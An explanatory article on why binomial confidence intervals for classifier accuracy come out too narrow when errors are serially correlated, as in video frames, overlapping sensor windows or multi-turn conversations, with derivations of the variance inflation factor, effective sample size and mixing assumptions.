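# Confidence intervals for classifier accuracy when test examples are serially correlated

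## What does a confidence interval for accuracy claim, and what does it assume?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a video frame "genuine" or "manipulated", or ten seconds of accelerometer readings "walking" or "sitting". Evaluators measure its accuracy by running it on test examples whose classes they already know and calculating the share it gets right. A second test set from the same source would give a slightly different share, and evaluators usually express the size of this variation with a confidence interval.

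The textbook interval comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a series of independent trials. The examples in many test sets are not independent. For example, neighbouring frames of a video look alike, so a classifier that fails on one will probably fail on the next.

### The quantity and the interval

For n test examples, numbered in order t = 1, 2, …, n, the correctness indicator Cₜ is 1 when the classifier is right on example t and 0 when it is wrong. Measured accuracy is the average of the indicators, p̂ = (C₁ + … + Cₙ)/n. True accuracy, p, is the probability that the classifier is right on an example from the population of interest.

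Evaluators have to decide which population a confidence interval describes before they compute it. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. An interval based on the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark questions stay the same from one repetition to the next. If a classifier always returns the same output for the same input, its benchmark accuracy can be counted exactly, so an interval makes sense only if the test examples represent a wider population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption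 explicit for language models by treating the questions as draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

An interval's target is the quantity it should cover, together with the population and weighting that define it. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) shows how the weighting can matter. It compared two activity classifiers on HARTH, a set of accelerometer recordings from 22 people. The difference in accuracy was +0.07 percentage points when every window of data counted equally and −2.25 points when every uninterrupted stretch of recording counted equally, though both intervals included zero. The choice of population, whether further moments, further recordings or further people, becomes pressing once there are many recordings.

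Coverage is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true accuracy. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, write it as C(p, n), the probability that the interval contains the true value p when the test has n trials. The "95%" in a 95% interval therefore describes the procedure over many test sets, not any single interval, which either contains p or does not. If the procedure's assumptions fail, the actual coverage may be well below 95%.

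### Where independence enters the standard error

The standard error of measured accuracy is the standard deviation of p̂ over repeated tests. Deriving it takes three lines of algebra. A single indicator has mean p. Because it is only ever 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The variance of the average of n indicators is

Var(p̂) = (1/n²) × [ sum of all Var(Cₜ) + sum of all Cov(Cₛ, Cₜ) with s ≠ t ]

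The first sum has n terms, each equal to p(1 − p). The second has n(n − 1) terms, one for every ordered pair of different examples. Up to this point the algebra holds for any indicators with a common mean, however they depend on one another. **Independence enters here: it makes every covariance zero, and the whole second sum drops out.** What remains is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the binomial standard error:

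SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

With 10,000 examples, the first sum has 10,000 terms and the omitted second sum has 99,990,000. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyzes the same two sums for repeated answers from a language model, in the simple case where every pair has the same correlation ρ. It derives a variance 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance under independence. At n = 10,000, a correlation of 0.0001 between all pairs would nearly double the variance.

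*Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives a shorter derivation of the standard error. If the test examples are independent draws from one distribution, the number of errors is binomial, and the formula follows from the binomial variance. Error rate and accuracy have the same standard error, since p(1 − p) does not change when p and 1 − p are swapped.

The true p is unknown, so the standard interval puts p̂ in its place. The result is the Wald interval, at the 95% level

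p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

If a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 examples right, then p̂ = 0.9, p̂(1 − p̂)/n = 0.09/10,000 = 0.000009, and the standard error is 0.003. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.00588, so the 95% interval runs from 0.894 to 0.906. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, also has 10,000 test images, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives its 95% interval as roughly ±0.6 percentage points at 90% accuracy and ±0.3 percentage points at 97%.

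A naive binomial interval is any interval for accuracy that treats the n test examples as independent trials. The most common one is the Wald interval, which is imperfect even when the trials are independent. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for p = 0.5, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval is 0.951 with 17 trials but 0.919 with 40, because the number of correct predictions must be a whole number. This problem hardly matters with 1,000 errors among 10,000 examples, but it does matter when accuracy is close to 100%, where the Wilson and exact intervals are better choices.

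### Test data that come in order

Video is the plainest case of examples that are not separate trials. In *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy*, Hasan, Hera and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of manipulated faces on FaceForensics++, a standard collection. Their test set has 26,321 frames from 700 videos, or about 38 frames per video. Neighbouring frames often look alike. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), researchers took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, added up to ten frames on either side, and had people remove any that looked different. The median number of neighbours left was 20, so at least half of the videos had none removed.

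There is some evidence that classifiers make similar errors on similar images, although they need not. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) reports that a detector failed on 16 of 95 hoverflies, often by confusing them with bees. Only one of the 16 had correct detections in the preceding frames that could have been used to correct the failure. The count is small, but 15 of the 16 cases support the link between similar images and similar errors.

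Evaluators working with wearable-sensor data often create the dependence themselves by cutting a continuous recording into overlapping windows of fixed length. In the HARTH data, a window lasts 10 seconds and holds 500 readings. If a new window starts every 125 readings, each shares 375 readings with the next, and windows three places apart still share 125. With this overlap, Shi and colleagues had 41,938 test windows instead of 10,610, all from the same recordings of the same 22 people. Removing the overlap does not entirely remove the dependence. In a second dataset, they found weak dependence between neighbouring windows that shared no readings.

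Schessl (2026) points out in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* that, in a conversation, a language model's reply at any turn depends on all the text before it, and the user's next message depends on that reply. Errors can therefore carry forward. In *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a test of reasoning over several rounds, a model's next conclusion after its first wrong one was also wrong about 65–70% of the time, and by the fifth round after the error the figure was close to 100%.

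Such a figure shows dependence only when compared with the overall error rate. A model that was wrong two times in three regardless of its earlier answers would produce the same 65–70%, and models that are still wrong after five rounds may have been given the hardest puzzles. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) handles the second problem better by keeping only conversations in which the model was right more than 70% of the time when it received all the information at once. It still traces over 70–90% of the errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's own earlier responses.

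### Autocorrelation and stationarity

The covariances in the variance formula need a more convenient form. The lag-h autocorrelation, ρₕ, is the correlation between correctness indicators h places apart in the sequence:

ρₕ = Cov(Cₜ, Cₜ₊ₕ) / Var(Cₜ)

A short sequence shows how it works. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten frames and the indicators are

1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1

The average is 0.8. Subtracting it turns every 1 into 0.2 and every 0 into −0.8. The squares of these deviations add up to 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. The next step is to multiply each deviation by its right-hand neighbour, which gives nine products. The six 1-1 pairs give 0.04 each, the two mixed pairs give −0.16 each, and the single 0-0 pair gives 0.64. These products add up to 0.56, so the estimated lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.56/1.6 = 0.35.

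Move the two errors apart:

1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1

Accuracy is still 0.8. There are now five 1-1 pairs and four mixed ones, with a sum of −0.44, and the estimate becomes −0.275. The binomial standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10) = 0.126 for both sequences, because the formula uses only the number of correct answers and takes no account of where they fall. (Ten indicators are far too few for a serious estimate. Across all 45 possible orders of eight 1s and two 0s, the estimate averages −0.1 rather than 0.)

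Autocorrelation in real data can be positive or negative. Schessl computed lag-1 autocorrelations for 66 turn-by-turn measures in 202 conversations and found averages from −0.393 to 0.922. The highest averages were for running totals, which by definition include earlier turns. The measures described the text, such as how well it compresses, rather than whether a classifier was correct. The range therefore shows how much autocorrelation can vary in conversation data, but not where in that range a classifier's errors would fall.

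Writing autocorrelation as ρₕ, which depends on the lag h but not on the time t, assumes that frames 5 and 6 are related in the same way as frames 5,005 and 5,006. A sequence is stationary if its mean and autocorrelations stay the same throughout. Engineers sometimes discard data to make this assumption plausible. For example, *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) uses the same definition of autocorrelation for measurements on computer networks, but only after a start-up period has passed.

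Ten indicators cannot establish stationarity. Take

1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0

The lag-1 autocorrelation estimate is 0.475. This could be because a steady process happened to end on a burst of errors, or because it got dark after the eighth frame and the classifier does not work in the dark. In the second case, there is no single p for the average to estimate.

### Leakage and dependence are different faults

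Leakage, which people often think of first when they hear that test data "are not independent", is a different problem from dependence among test examples. It involves the relationship between the training data and the test data, and it biases the accuracy estimate itself. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage as model development receiving information that would be unavailable for the target prediction. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a classifier trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from recordings of the brain's electrical activity scored above 99% when segments from the same people were in both the training and test sets, but its accuracy on new people was indistinguishable from chance.

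Leakage is common in ordered data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audited the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series, and found 41 in which the test set was not independent of the training set. In one, 67 of the 180 test series were exact copies of training series.

Dependence among the test examples does not bias measured accuracy if the sequence is stationary and every indicator has mean p. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent, so the expected value of p̂ is p however strongly the errors cluster. But the binomial standard error is wrong, because its formula leaves out the covariances between indicators, which are not zero. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Answers to questions about the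 same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 without changing the score.

A test set can contain duplicates without overlapping the training set, and it can overlap the training set without containing duplicates. Suppose someone copies every row of a clean 10,000-example test file. Accuracy stays at 0.9 and nothing has leaked, but the naive standard error falls from 0.003 to 0.0021 even though the copies add no information. In CIFAR-10, the problem is overlap with the training set, where about 800 of the 10,000 test images have near-duplicates, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* If a classifier with 9,000 correct answers got all 800 of those right, it got 8,200 of the other 9,200 right, an accuracy of 0.891. That is outside the interval of 0.894 to 0.906, and adding test images with the same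 proportion of near-duplicates would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Leakage between training and test data is easy to confuse with correlation within the test set, because one practice can cause both. When evaluators cut a recording into overlapping windows and randomly assign them to training and test sets, near-copies end up on both sides of the split and also alongside each other in the test set. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for smartphone models trained to recognise positions in a mine, a random split overstated performance by 0.14 for a new phone and by 0.41 for a new person.

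The usual remedy is to keep all data from one person or video on the same side of the train-test split. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) recommends this for texts by the same author but treats overly narrow intervals as a separate problem with its own correction. Shi and colleagues say more directly that holding out people does not justify an interval that counts their windows as independent. Hasan and colleagues split their data by video, but their test set still has 38 frames per video.

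### The classifier stays fixed

All of this assumes that the classifier is trained and fixed, so only the test data varies between repetitions. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes this case from questions about a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns training data into a classifier. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells wants to know the accuracy of the one classifier inside it, and for this Dietterich recommends the binomial interval, given a large separate test set of independent examples. If the company instead sells a mail filter that keeps learning from its user, it needs to know how accurate the resulting classifiers tend to be. That question adds two sources of variation, the choice of training data and the randomness inside the training procedure, and the only way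 to measure them is to train more than once.

That variation can be large. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration of their mine model many times. The average decisively passed a test against chance, but the worst 5% of runs fell more than ten times below chance level. An interval computed from a single trained model could not have shown this variation.

Mixing the two sources in one interval is risky. Hasan and colleagues trained their main detector three times, pooled the three sets of verdicts on 653 test videos from a second collection, Celeb-DF v2, and resampled videos to get an interval of 91.7% to 94.0%, or about ±1.15 points. The binomial formula gives almost exactly that width for 3 × 653 = 1,959 independent verdicts. But three detectors with the same design and training data surely tend to misclassify the same videos, so the pooled verdicts hold less information than 1,959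 independent ones would. For one fixed detector and 653 independent videos, the formula gives ±2.0 points.

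## Why is the binomial interval too narrow when errors cluster in time?

When errors come in bursts, the covariances that the binomial formula leaves out are mostly positive, so measured accuracy varies more from one test to the next than the formula implies. For a stationary sequence, the autocorrelations ρₕ determine exactly how much more.

### Putting the covariances back

In a stationary sequence, all n variances in the general formula for Var(p̂) are p(1 − p), and the covariance between two examples h places apart is p(1 − p)ρₕ.

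It remains to count the pairs. A sequence of n examples contains n − 1 pairs of neighbours, n − 2 pairs that are two places apart and, in general, n − h pairs that are h places apart. With four examples, that makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 pairs. The sum of covariances includes each pair twice, once in each order, so the pairs at distance h contribute 2(n − h) × p(1 − p)ρₕ. Adding up all distances from h = 1 to h = n − 1 gives

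Var(p̂) = (1/n²) × [ n p(1 − p) + 2 Σ (n − h) p(1 − p) ρₕ ]

and taking n p(1 − p) outside the brackets leaves

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n × [ 1 + 2 Σ (1 − h/n) ρₕ ]

The part before the brackets is the binomial variance, and the part inside is the variance inflation factor, which is the true variance of measured accuracy divided by its variance under independence. This factor equals 1 when all the autocorrelations are zero. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision.

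The same reasoning applies beyond classifiers. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the same formula for averages from computer simulations, where the factor for a long run is usually called the integrated autocorrelation time. Scandurra, Alexias and de Villiers (2025), in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence*, use it to decide when a simulation of fluid flow has run long enough. Anglin instead starts from an estimate of the true variance and divides p̂(1 − p̂) by it to get the effective sample size, which then replaces n in a standard interval formula, such as the Wilson interval.

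We can check this factor on the test file in which someone copied every row. The file has 20,000 rows, with each of the 10,000 original examples next to its copy. About half of neighbouring pairs are copies, with a correlation of 1, and the other half are unrelated, so the average lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.5. The autocorrelations at longer lags are zero. The factor is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the effective sample size is 20,000 / 2 = 10,000, the number of examples before the copying.

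### Correlation that fades at a constant rate

The formula uses every autocorrelation from lag 1 to lag n − 1. The simplest assumption is that each one is a fixed fraction of the one before, so ρₕ = ρʰ. With ρ = 0.8, the autocorrelation is 0.8 at lag 1, 0.64 at lag 2, 0.11 at lag 10 and 0.01 at lag 20. A first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus independent noise, has this pattern. A two-state Markov chain, its counterpart for sequences of 0s and 1s, has it too.

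If n is large, ρʰ becomes negligible long before h/n matters, so the weights (1 − h/n) are close to 1 wherever they count. Without them, the sum is a geometric series, ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = ρ/(1 − ρ), and the factor becomes

1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

If ρ = 0.8 for the classifier with 9,000 correct answers out of 10,000, the factor is 1.8/0.2 = 9, and the effective sample size is 10,000/9, or about 1,111. The standard error grows by the square root of the factor, from 0.003 to 0.009. The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.009, or about 0.0176, so the 95% interval runs from 0.882 to 0.918, compared with 0.894 to 0.906 for the naive interval.

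The 9 is the sum 1 + 4 + 4. An example in the middle of the sequence counts 1 for itself and 4 for the correlated neighbours on each side, because the series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4.

Some analysts divide n by the lag at which the autocorrelation first drops below 1/e, about 0.37. This effectively counts each example's correlation with either earlier or later examples, but not both. When ρₕ = ρʰ, the lag is −1/ln ρ, which is about 4.5 for ρ = 0.8. With n = 10,000, this gives an effective sample size of about 2,230 instead of 1,111. *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026), which corrects measurements from an Apollo 17 traverse for autocorrelation, rejects the 1/e lag because it gives about twice the true number of independent samples in strongly correlated data.

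The large-n rule adds little error in a test of ordinary length. Its factor, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), exceeds the exact one by 2ρ(1 − ρⁿ)/(n(1 − ρ)²), which is 0.004 in the running example. With only 20 examples, the exact factor would be 7.0 instead of 9.

A small effective sample size causes a different problem, because the interval also relies on measured accuracy being roughly normally distributed. In *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, Zwiers and von Storch (1993) simulated autoregressive series with known autocorrelation and tested a true hypothesis about the mean at the 5% level. Even with the correct effective sample size, the test rejected noticeably less than 5% of the time when that size was below about 30. When they estimated the autocorrelation from a short series instead, the test rejected too often. They recommend the ordinary corrected test only for effective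 sample sizes above 30, and 1,111 is well above that.

### How often the naive interval misses

The naive interval contains p whenever p̂ lands within 1.96 naive standard errors of it. The true standard error is larger than the naive one by the square root of the variance inflation factor (VIF), so 1.96 naive standard errors are only 1.96/√VIF true ones. If p̂ is approximately normal, then

coverage = 2Φ(1.96/√VIF) − 1

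where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the running example, 1.96/3 = 0.653 and Φ(0.653) = 0.743, so coverage is 2 × 0.743 − 1 = 0.486. An interval labelled 95% contains the true accuracy about 49% of the time.

The table gives the same calculation for other values of ρ, with 10,000 examples and an accuracy of 90%.

| ρ | Variance inflation factor | Effective sample size | Correct 95% margin (percentage points) | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
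|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.59 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 6,667 | ±0.72 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3,333 | ±1.02 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1,111 | ±1.76 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 256 | ±3.67 | 25% |

A ρ of only 0.17 is enough to lower coverage to 90%. When ρ is close to 1, small increases in it raise the factor sharply, from 19 at 0.90 to 39 at 0.95 and 199 at 0.99.

A longer test does not improve coverage, because n does not appear in the coverage formula. With ρ = 0.8, collecting a hundred times as many examples makes both the naive and the correct interval ten times narrower, so the naive one is still a third of the correct width. Its coverage would be 49% even with a million examples.

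Shi and colleagues simulated the effect at more moderate levels of dependence. They generated correctness indicators for pairs of classifiers with the same true accuracy, then tested for a difference at the 5% level as if the windows were independent. The test falsely found a difference in 5.4% of cases when the windows did not overlap, 8.5% when they overlapped by half and 16.9% when they overlapped by three quarters. By the formula above, 16.9% corresponds to a variance inflation factor of about 2.

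The correction is small when the autocorrelation is low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to produce 61 long forecasts, one for every sixth day of 2020, and measured the autocorrelation of the forecast errors. These errors are continuous rather than 0s and 1s, but the same variance formula applies. For forecasts 35 days ahead, the lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.08, which multiplies the variance of the average error by 1.08/0.92 = 1.17 and makes the 61 forecasts equivalent to about 52 independent ones. The standard error grows by 8%, and a 95% interval that ignored the correlation would still have a coverage of about 93%. For forecasts of 1 to 15 days, the autocorrelation was below 0.01.

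With 61 values, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of roughly 1/√61 = 0.13, so an estimate of 0.08 is compatible with no correlation. The six days between forecasts probably help keep the correlation low, whereas consecutive video frames are a fraction of a second apart.

### Correlated inputs are not correlated errors

The ρₕ in the formula is the autocorrelation of the correctness indicators. The derivation does not use the inputs or the labels. An accelerometer on a sleeping person produces nearly the same readings and the same label for hours, but if the classifier's mistakes come from momentary sensor glitches, they may be independent. Conversely, if someone showed objects to a camera in random order, the labels would be independent, but a smear on the lens would still cause a long run of errors.

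A classifier's output and its correctness can also change independently. *Instant Video Models* (2025) defines the stability of a frame-by-frame model by the average difference between its predictions on adjacent frames, and treats this separately from accuracy. A classifier that labels three frames of a wolf "dog", "fox" and "coyote" is unstable, but its correctness indicators are 0, 0, 0 because every label is wrong. If a classifier keeps answering "walking" after the person has sat down, its output is perfectly stable while its correctness indicator switches from 1 to 0.

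Classifiers evidently get some frames right and near-copies of them wrong. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, small natural changes between frames that people judged to look alike lowered classifiers' accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points in one collection and 10 in the other. These figures do not give the autocorrelation, though, which evaluators can calculate only from the sequence of indicators.

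Correctness can be only weakly correlated across frames even in smooth video, where neighbouring frames look alike. Let Qₜ be the probability that the classifier is right on frame t given the conditions at that moment, such as the light, and suppose that outcomes on different frames are independent given the conditions. The covariance between the correctness indicators of two frames then equals the covariance between their values of Q. Suppose the light is good half the time, with Q = 0.95, and poor the other half, with Q = 0.85. Average accuracy is then 0.9, the variance of Q is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the variance of an indicator is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The autocorrelation of the indicators therefore cannot exceed 0.0025/0.09 ≈ 0.028, however slowly the light changes. If Q were 0.9 in all conditions, the autocorrelation would be zero.

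When estimating autocorrelation, evaluators also have to measure deviations from the right mean. *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, a course page on climate statistics, uses an example of 160 seasonal temperatures with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.91, which the rule reduces to an effective sample size of about 7. But these temperatures have a warming trend, and a trend makes neighbouring values alike even when the fluctuations around it are independent. The page notes that some researchers subtract the trend line first and use the autocorrelation of the residuals, which gives a narrower interval in this example. If a classifier steadily got worse during a test, it would be similarly unclear whether to subtract the trend.

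### Negative autocorrelation

If an error makes the next error less likely, the autocorrelation is negative and the binomial interval is too wide. This might happen with a camera that refocuses after each failure.

Negative autocorrelation can add only a little precision when the classifier is accurate. The lag-1 autocorrelation ρ is most negative when two errors never occur in a row. At 90% accuracy, the covariance between neighbours is then 0 − 0.1² = −0.01, and dividing by the variance, 0.09, gives ρ = −0.11. The factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is therefore 0.8, so the 10,000 examples give as much precision as 12,500 independent ones, and the naive interval has about 97% coverage.

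In other kinds of data, negative autocorrelation can raise the effective sample size far above n. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, considers the differences between successive independent measurements, which have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5 and no correlation at longer lags. Their effective sample size is about n². The weights (1 − h/n) are essential here, since the factor is 1/n with them and 0 without them. Zięba adds that correlations are positive in the vast majority of natural stationary processes.

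### When the lag-1 autocorrelation is not enough

The rule (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) uses only ρ, the correlation between neighbouring examples, but ρ determines the factor only if the correlation between examples h steps apart is ρʰ.

A five-point moving average of independent numbers has autocorrelations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, then zero. Its lag-1 value is the same as in the running example, so the rule gives a factor of 9. But the autocorrelations sum to 2, so the correct factor is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and an interval based on the rule would be about a third too wide. For the duplicated test file, which has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the rule would give a factor of 3, but the correct factor is 2.

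Slow decay after a small first value is more dangerous, because the interval comes out too narrow. In the video with good and poor light, suppose that the light changes at random, on average once every 200 frames. The autocorrelation of Q is then 0.99ʰ, and that of the indicators is 0.0278 × 0.99ʰ. Between neighbours it is only 0.0275, so the lag-1 rule gives a factor of 1.06. But the correlation is still 0.010 at a distance of 100 frames, and hundreds of such small terms add up. The sum of 0.99ʰ over all lags is 99, so the true factor is 1 + 2 × 0.0278 × 99 = 6.5.

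The naive interval would have a coverage of 56% in this case, and the lag-1 correction would raise it to 57%.

More generally, if the autocorrelations start at ρ₁ and each later one is φ times the one before, the factor for a long sequence is

1 + 2ρ₁/(1 − φ)

The usual rule is the special case in which ρ₁ and φ are equal. Statisticians call a process with this more flexible pattern ARMA(1,1). Adding independent noise to a slowly changing component produces one. *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models* (2022) calculates variance inflation for both ARMA(1,1) and first-order autoregressive processes. Correctness indicators may well behave this way, since each one depends on both lasting conditions and chance details of a single frame.

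Climate researchers have encountered this problem in real data. Moyhu (2013), a climate blog, recounts that Foster and Rahmstorf argued in 2011 that the first-order autoregressive model was inadequate and that ARMA(1,1) better matched the observed autocorrelations. *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record* (2016) found that the autoregressive model understated the slowest variations in global temperature. The paper adopted a model with five coefficients, which led to more cautious conclusions about the trend. It also simulated a different process, for which the autoregressive model overstated the slowest variations. Evaluators cannot tell the direction of the error from the lag-1 autocorrelation alone, so they need autocorrelations at longer lags or another variance estimate that includes them.

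### Where the idea came from

Zięba traces the variance formula for a mean to a 1935 paper by J. Bartels on geophysical time series. Researchers in several fields later introduced the effective sample size, largely independently and under at least ten names. Many were meteorologists, whose data are known for autocorrelation.

In the same year, the statistician M. S. Bartlett studied a related problem in *Some aspects of the time correlation problem* (1935), the correlation between two time series rather than the mean of one. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, credit Bartlett as the first to argue that dependence between observations is a more serious problem than non-normality. For two unrelated autoregressive series with lag-1 autocorrelations ρ₁ and ρ₂, Bartlett's effective sample size is n(1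 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂).

"The Effective Number of Independent Observations in an Autocorrelated Time-Series" (Bayley and Hammersley, 1946) introduced both the exact formula and a large-n approximation that omits the weights (1 − h/n). According to Zięba, the printed approximation is wrong by a factor of two.

Thiébaux and Zwiers pointed out in 1984, and Zwiers and von Storch repeat, that a sequence's effective sample size depends on which statistic the analyst computes, because autocorrelation affects the precision of different statistics by different amounts. For example, if two unrelated series each have 10,000 values and ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size for the mean of either series is 1,111. For the correlation between them, Bartlett's formula gives 10,000 × 0.36/1.64, or about 2,195. The 1,111 in the running example likewise applies to the classifier's accuracy on that sequence. An evaluator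 who also wants an interval for its lead over a second classifier has to calculate a new effective sample size from the autocorrelations of the difference.

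## What does it mean to assume that dependence is limited?

The variance inflation factor depends on the autocorrelation at every lag up to n − 1. An evaluator with only one test sequence must estimate these autocorrelations from it, and cannot do so without assuming something about examples that are far apart.

### Why one sequence is not enough

A sequence of 10,000 examples has 9,999 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at lag 9,999, and a single pair gives almost no information about a correlation. Using every lag anyway leads to a useless answer. The deviations Cₜ − p̂ always add up to zero, so the square of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying out that square gives the sum of the squared deviations plus twice the products at all lags. Dividing by the sum of the squared deviations leaves

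1 + 2 Σ rₕ = 0

where rₕ is the estimated lag-h autocorrelation. (The weights 1 − h/n are already included, because the estimate at lag h adds up only n − h products.) In the ten-frame example with an estimated lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.35, the other eight estimates add up to −0.85. An evaluator who put all the estimates into the variance formula would get a standard error of zero for any data whatsoever.

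The evaluator therefore has to drop or shrink the estimates at long lags, which is safe only if the true autocorrelations there are small. It is unsafe if, for example, the camera's mounting sets the classifier's probability of being right for a whole recording, at 0.95 or 0.85 with equal chance, and outcomes are otherwise independent. The outcomes on any two frames of a recording then have a correlation of 0.028, however far apart the frames are. Over many recordings the average accuracy is 0.9, and accuracy measured on 10,000 frames from one recording has a standard error of about 0.05. But the frames of any one recording look exactly like independent trials, and a standard error calculated from them will be between 0.002 and 0.004. The evaluator cannot detect the correlation from one recording, because deviations can be measured only from that recording's own average.

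### Four assumptions, from strongest to weakest

Statisticians exclude such cases by assuming that dependence fades with distance. A common measure of dependence between the past and the future of a stationary sequence is the α-mixing coefficient:

α(h) = sup | P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) |

Here A is any event that depends only on examples up to some time t, B is any event that depends only on examples from time t + h onwards, and "sup" means the largest value over all such pairs (strictly, the least upper bound). *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions* (Bradley, 2005) gives the range of α(h) as 0 to 1/4, with 0 only when past and future are independent. If A is "right on example t" and B is "right on example t + h", the difference inside the bars is the covariance of two correctness indicators, so their autocovariance at lag h never exceeds α(h) in absolute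 value.

The strongest assumption short of independence is m-dependence. *A central limit theorem for m-dependent variables* (Janson, 2021) defines it to mean that the examples up to any position k are jointly independent of all examples after position k + m, so α(h) = 0 for every h above m. For example, a five-point moving average of independent numbers is 4-dependent. Only the autocorrelations at lags 1 to m can differ from zero, so the sum in the variance formula stops at lag m.

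The assumption also gives a central limit theorem, so measured accuracy is approximately normal in a long test. Hoeffding and Robbins proved this for a fixed m, as did Diananda. Janson's version allows m to grow with n. For correctness indicators, its condition holds if m becomes negligible compared with the standard deviation of the number of correct answers as n grows. With 10,000 examples, 90% accuracy and a variance inflation factor of 4, that standard deviation is 60, so m = 3 is small by comparison.

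The one exception is when the long-run variance is zero. The long-run variance is the variance of one indicator plus twice the sum of its autocovariances at all positive lags. *On degenerate sums of m-dependent variables* (Janson, 2013) shows that the limit is then generally not normal. For example, when the differences between successive independent measurements are added, all but the first and last measurements cancel. A classifier whose errors come in bursts does not have this problem.

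A two-state Markov chain with ρ = 0.8 is not m-dependent for any m, because its autocorrelation at lag h, 0.8ʰ, never reaches zero. It does satisfy the next assumption, geometric decay, which requires α(h) to be at most A × rʰ for some constants A and r < 1. Bradley's survey gives this rate for every stationary Markov chain with finitely many states, as long as the chain can get from any state to any other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. Geometric decay gives a central limit theorem under the same condition on the long-run variance, and it makes the contribution of distant lags negligible. With ρ = 0.8, stopping the sum at lag 20 changes the variance inflation factor from 9 to 8.91.

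Correlation does not decay geometrically when conditions occasionally last for a very long time. Suppose a lamp's brightness stays constant for a random number of frames and is then redrawn independently. The correlation between the brightness of two frames is the probability that no redraw happened between them. If the probability that a setting lasts more than h frames falls as 1/h³, the correlation between frames h apart falls only as 1/h², because a randomly chosen frame is more likely to belong to a long-lasting setting. For large enough h, 1/h² is greater than any geometric bound.

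Mixing (specifically, α-mixing) requires only that α(h) approach zero, at any speed. The camera mount example violates this condition. Let A be the event that accuracy was above 0.9 over a long past stretch, and B the same event for a distant future stretch. A and B occur together half the time, but if they were independent, they would do so only a quarter of the time. The difference is 1/4, the largest value α(h) can take, and it stays the same at every distance h.

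Mixing alone does not guarantee a central limit theorem. For variables with a limited range, such as correctness indicators, and a positive long-run variance, the theorem holds if α(h) falls faster than 1/h. *A strictly stationary, "causal," 5-tuplewise independent counterexample to the central limit theorem* (Bradley, 2009) attributes this result to Merlevède and Peligrad, and describes a three-valued sequence with coefficients of order 1/h for which the theorem fails. Analysts often assume that the coefficients have a finite sum. This is enough because α(h) never increases with h, so a finite sum forces it to fall faster than 1/h.

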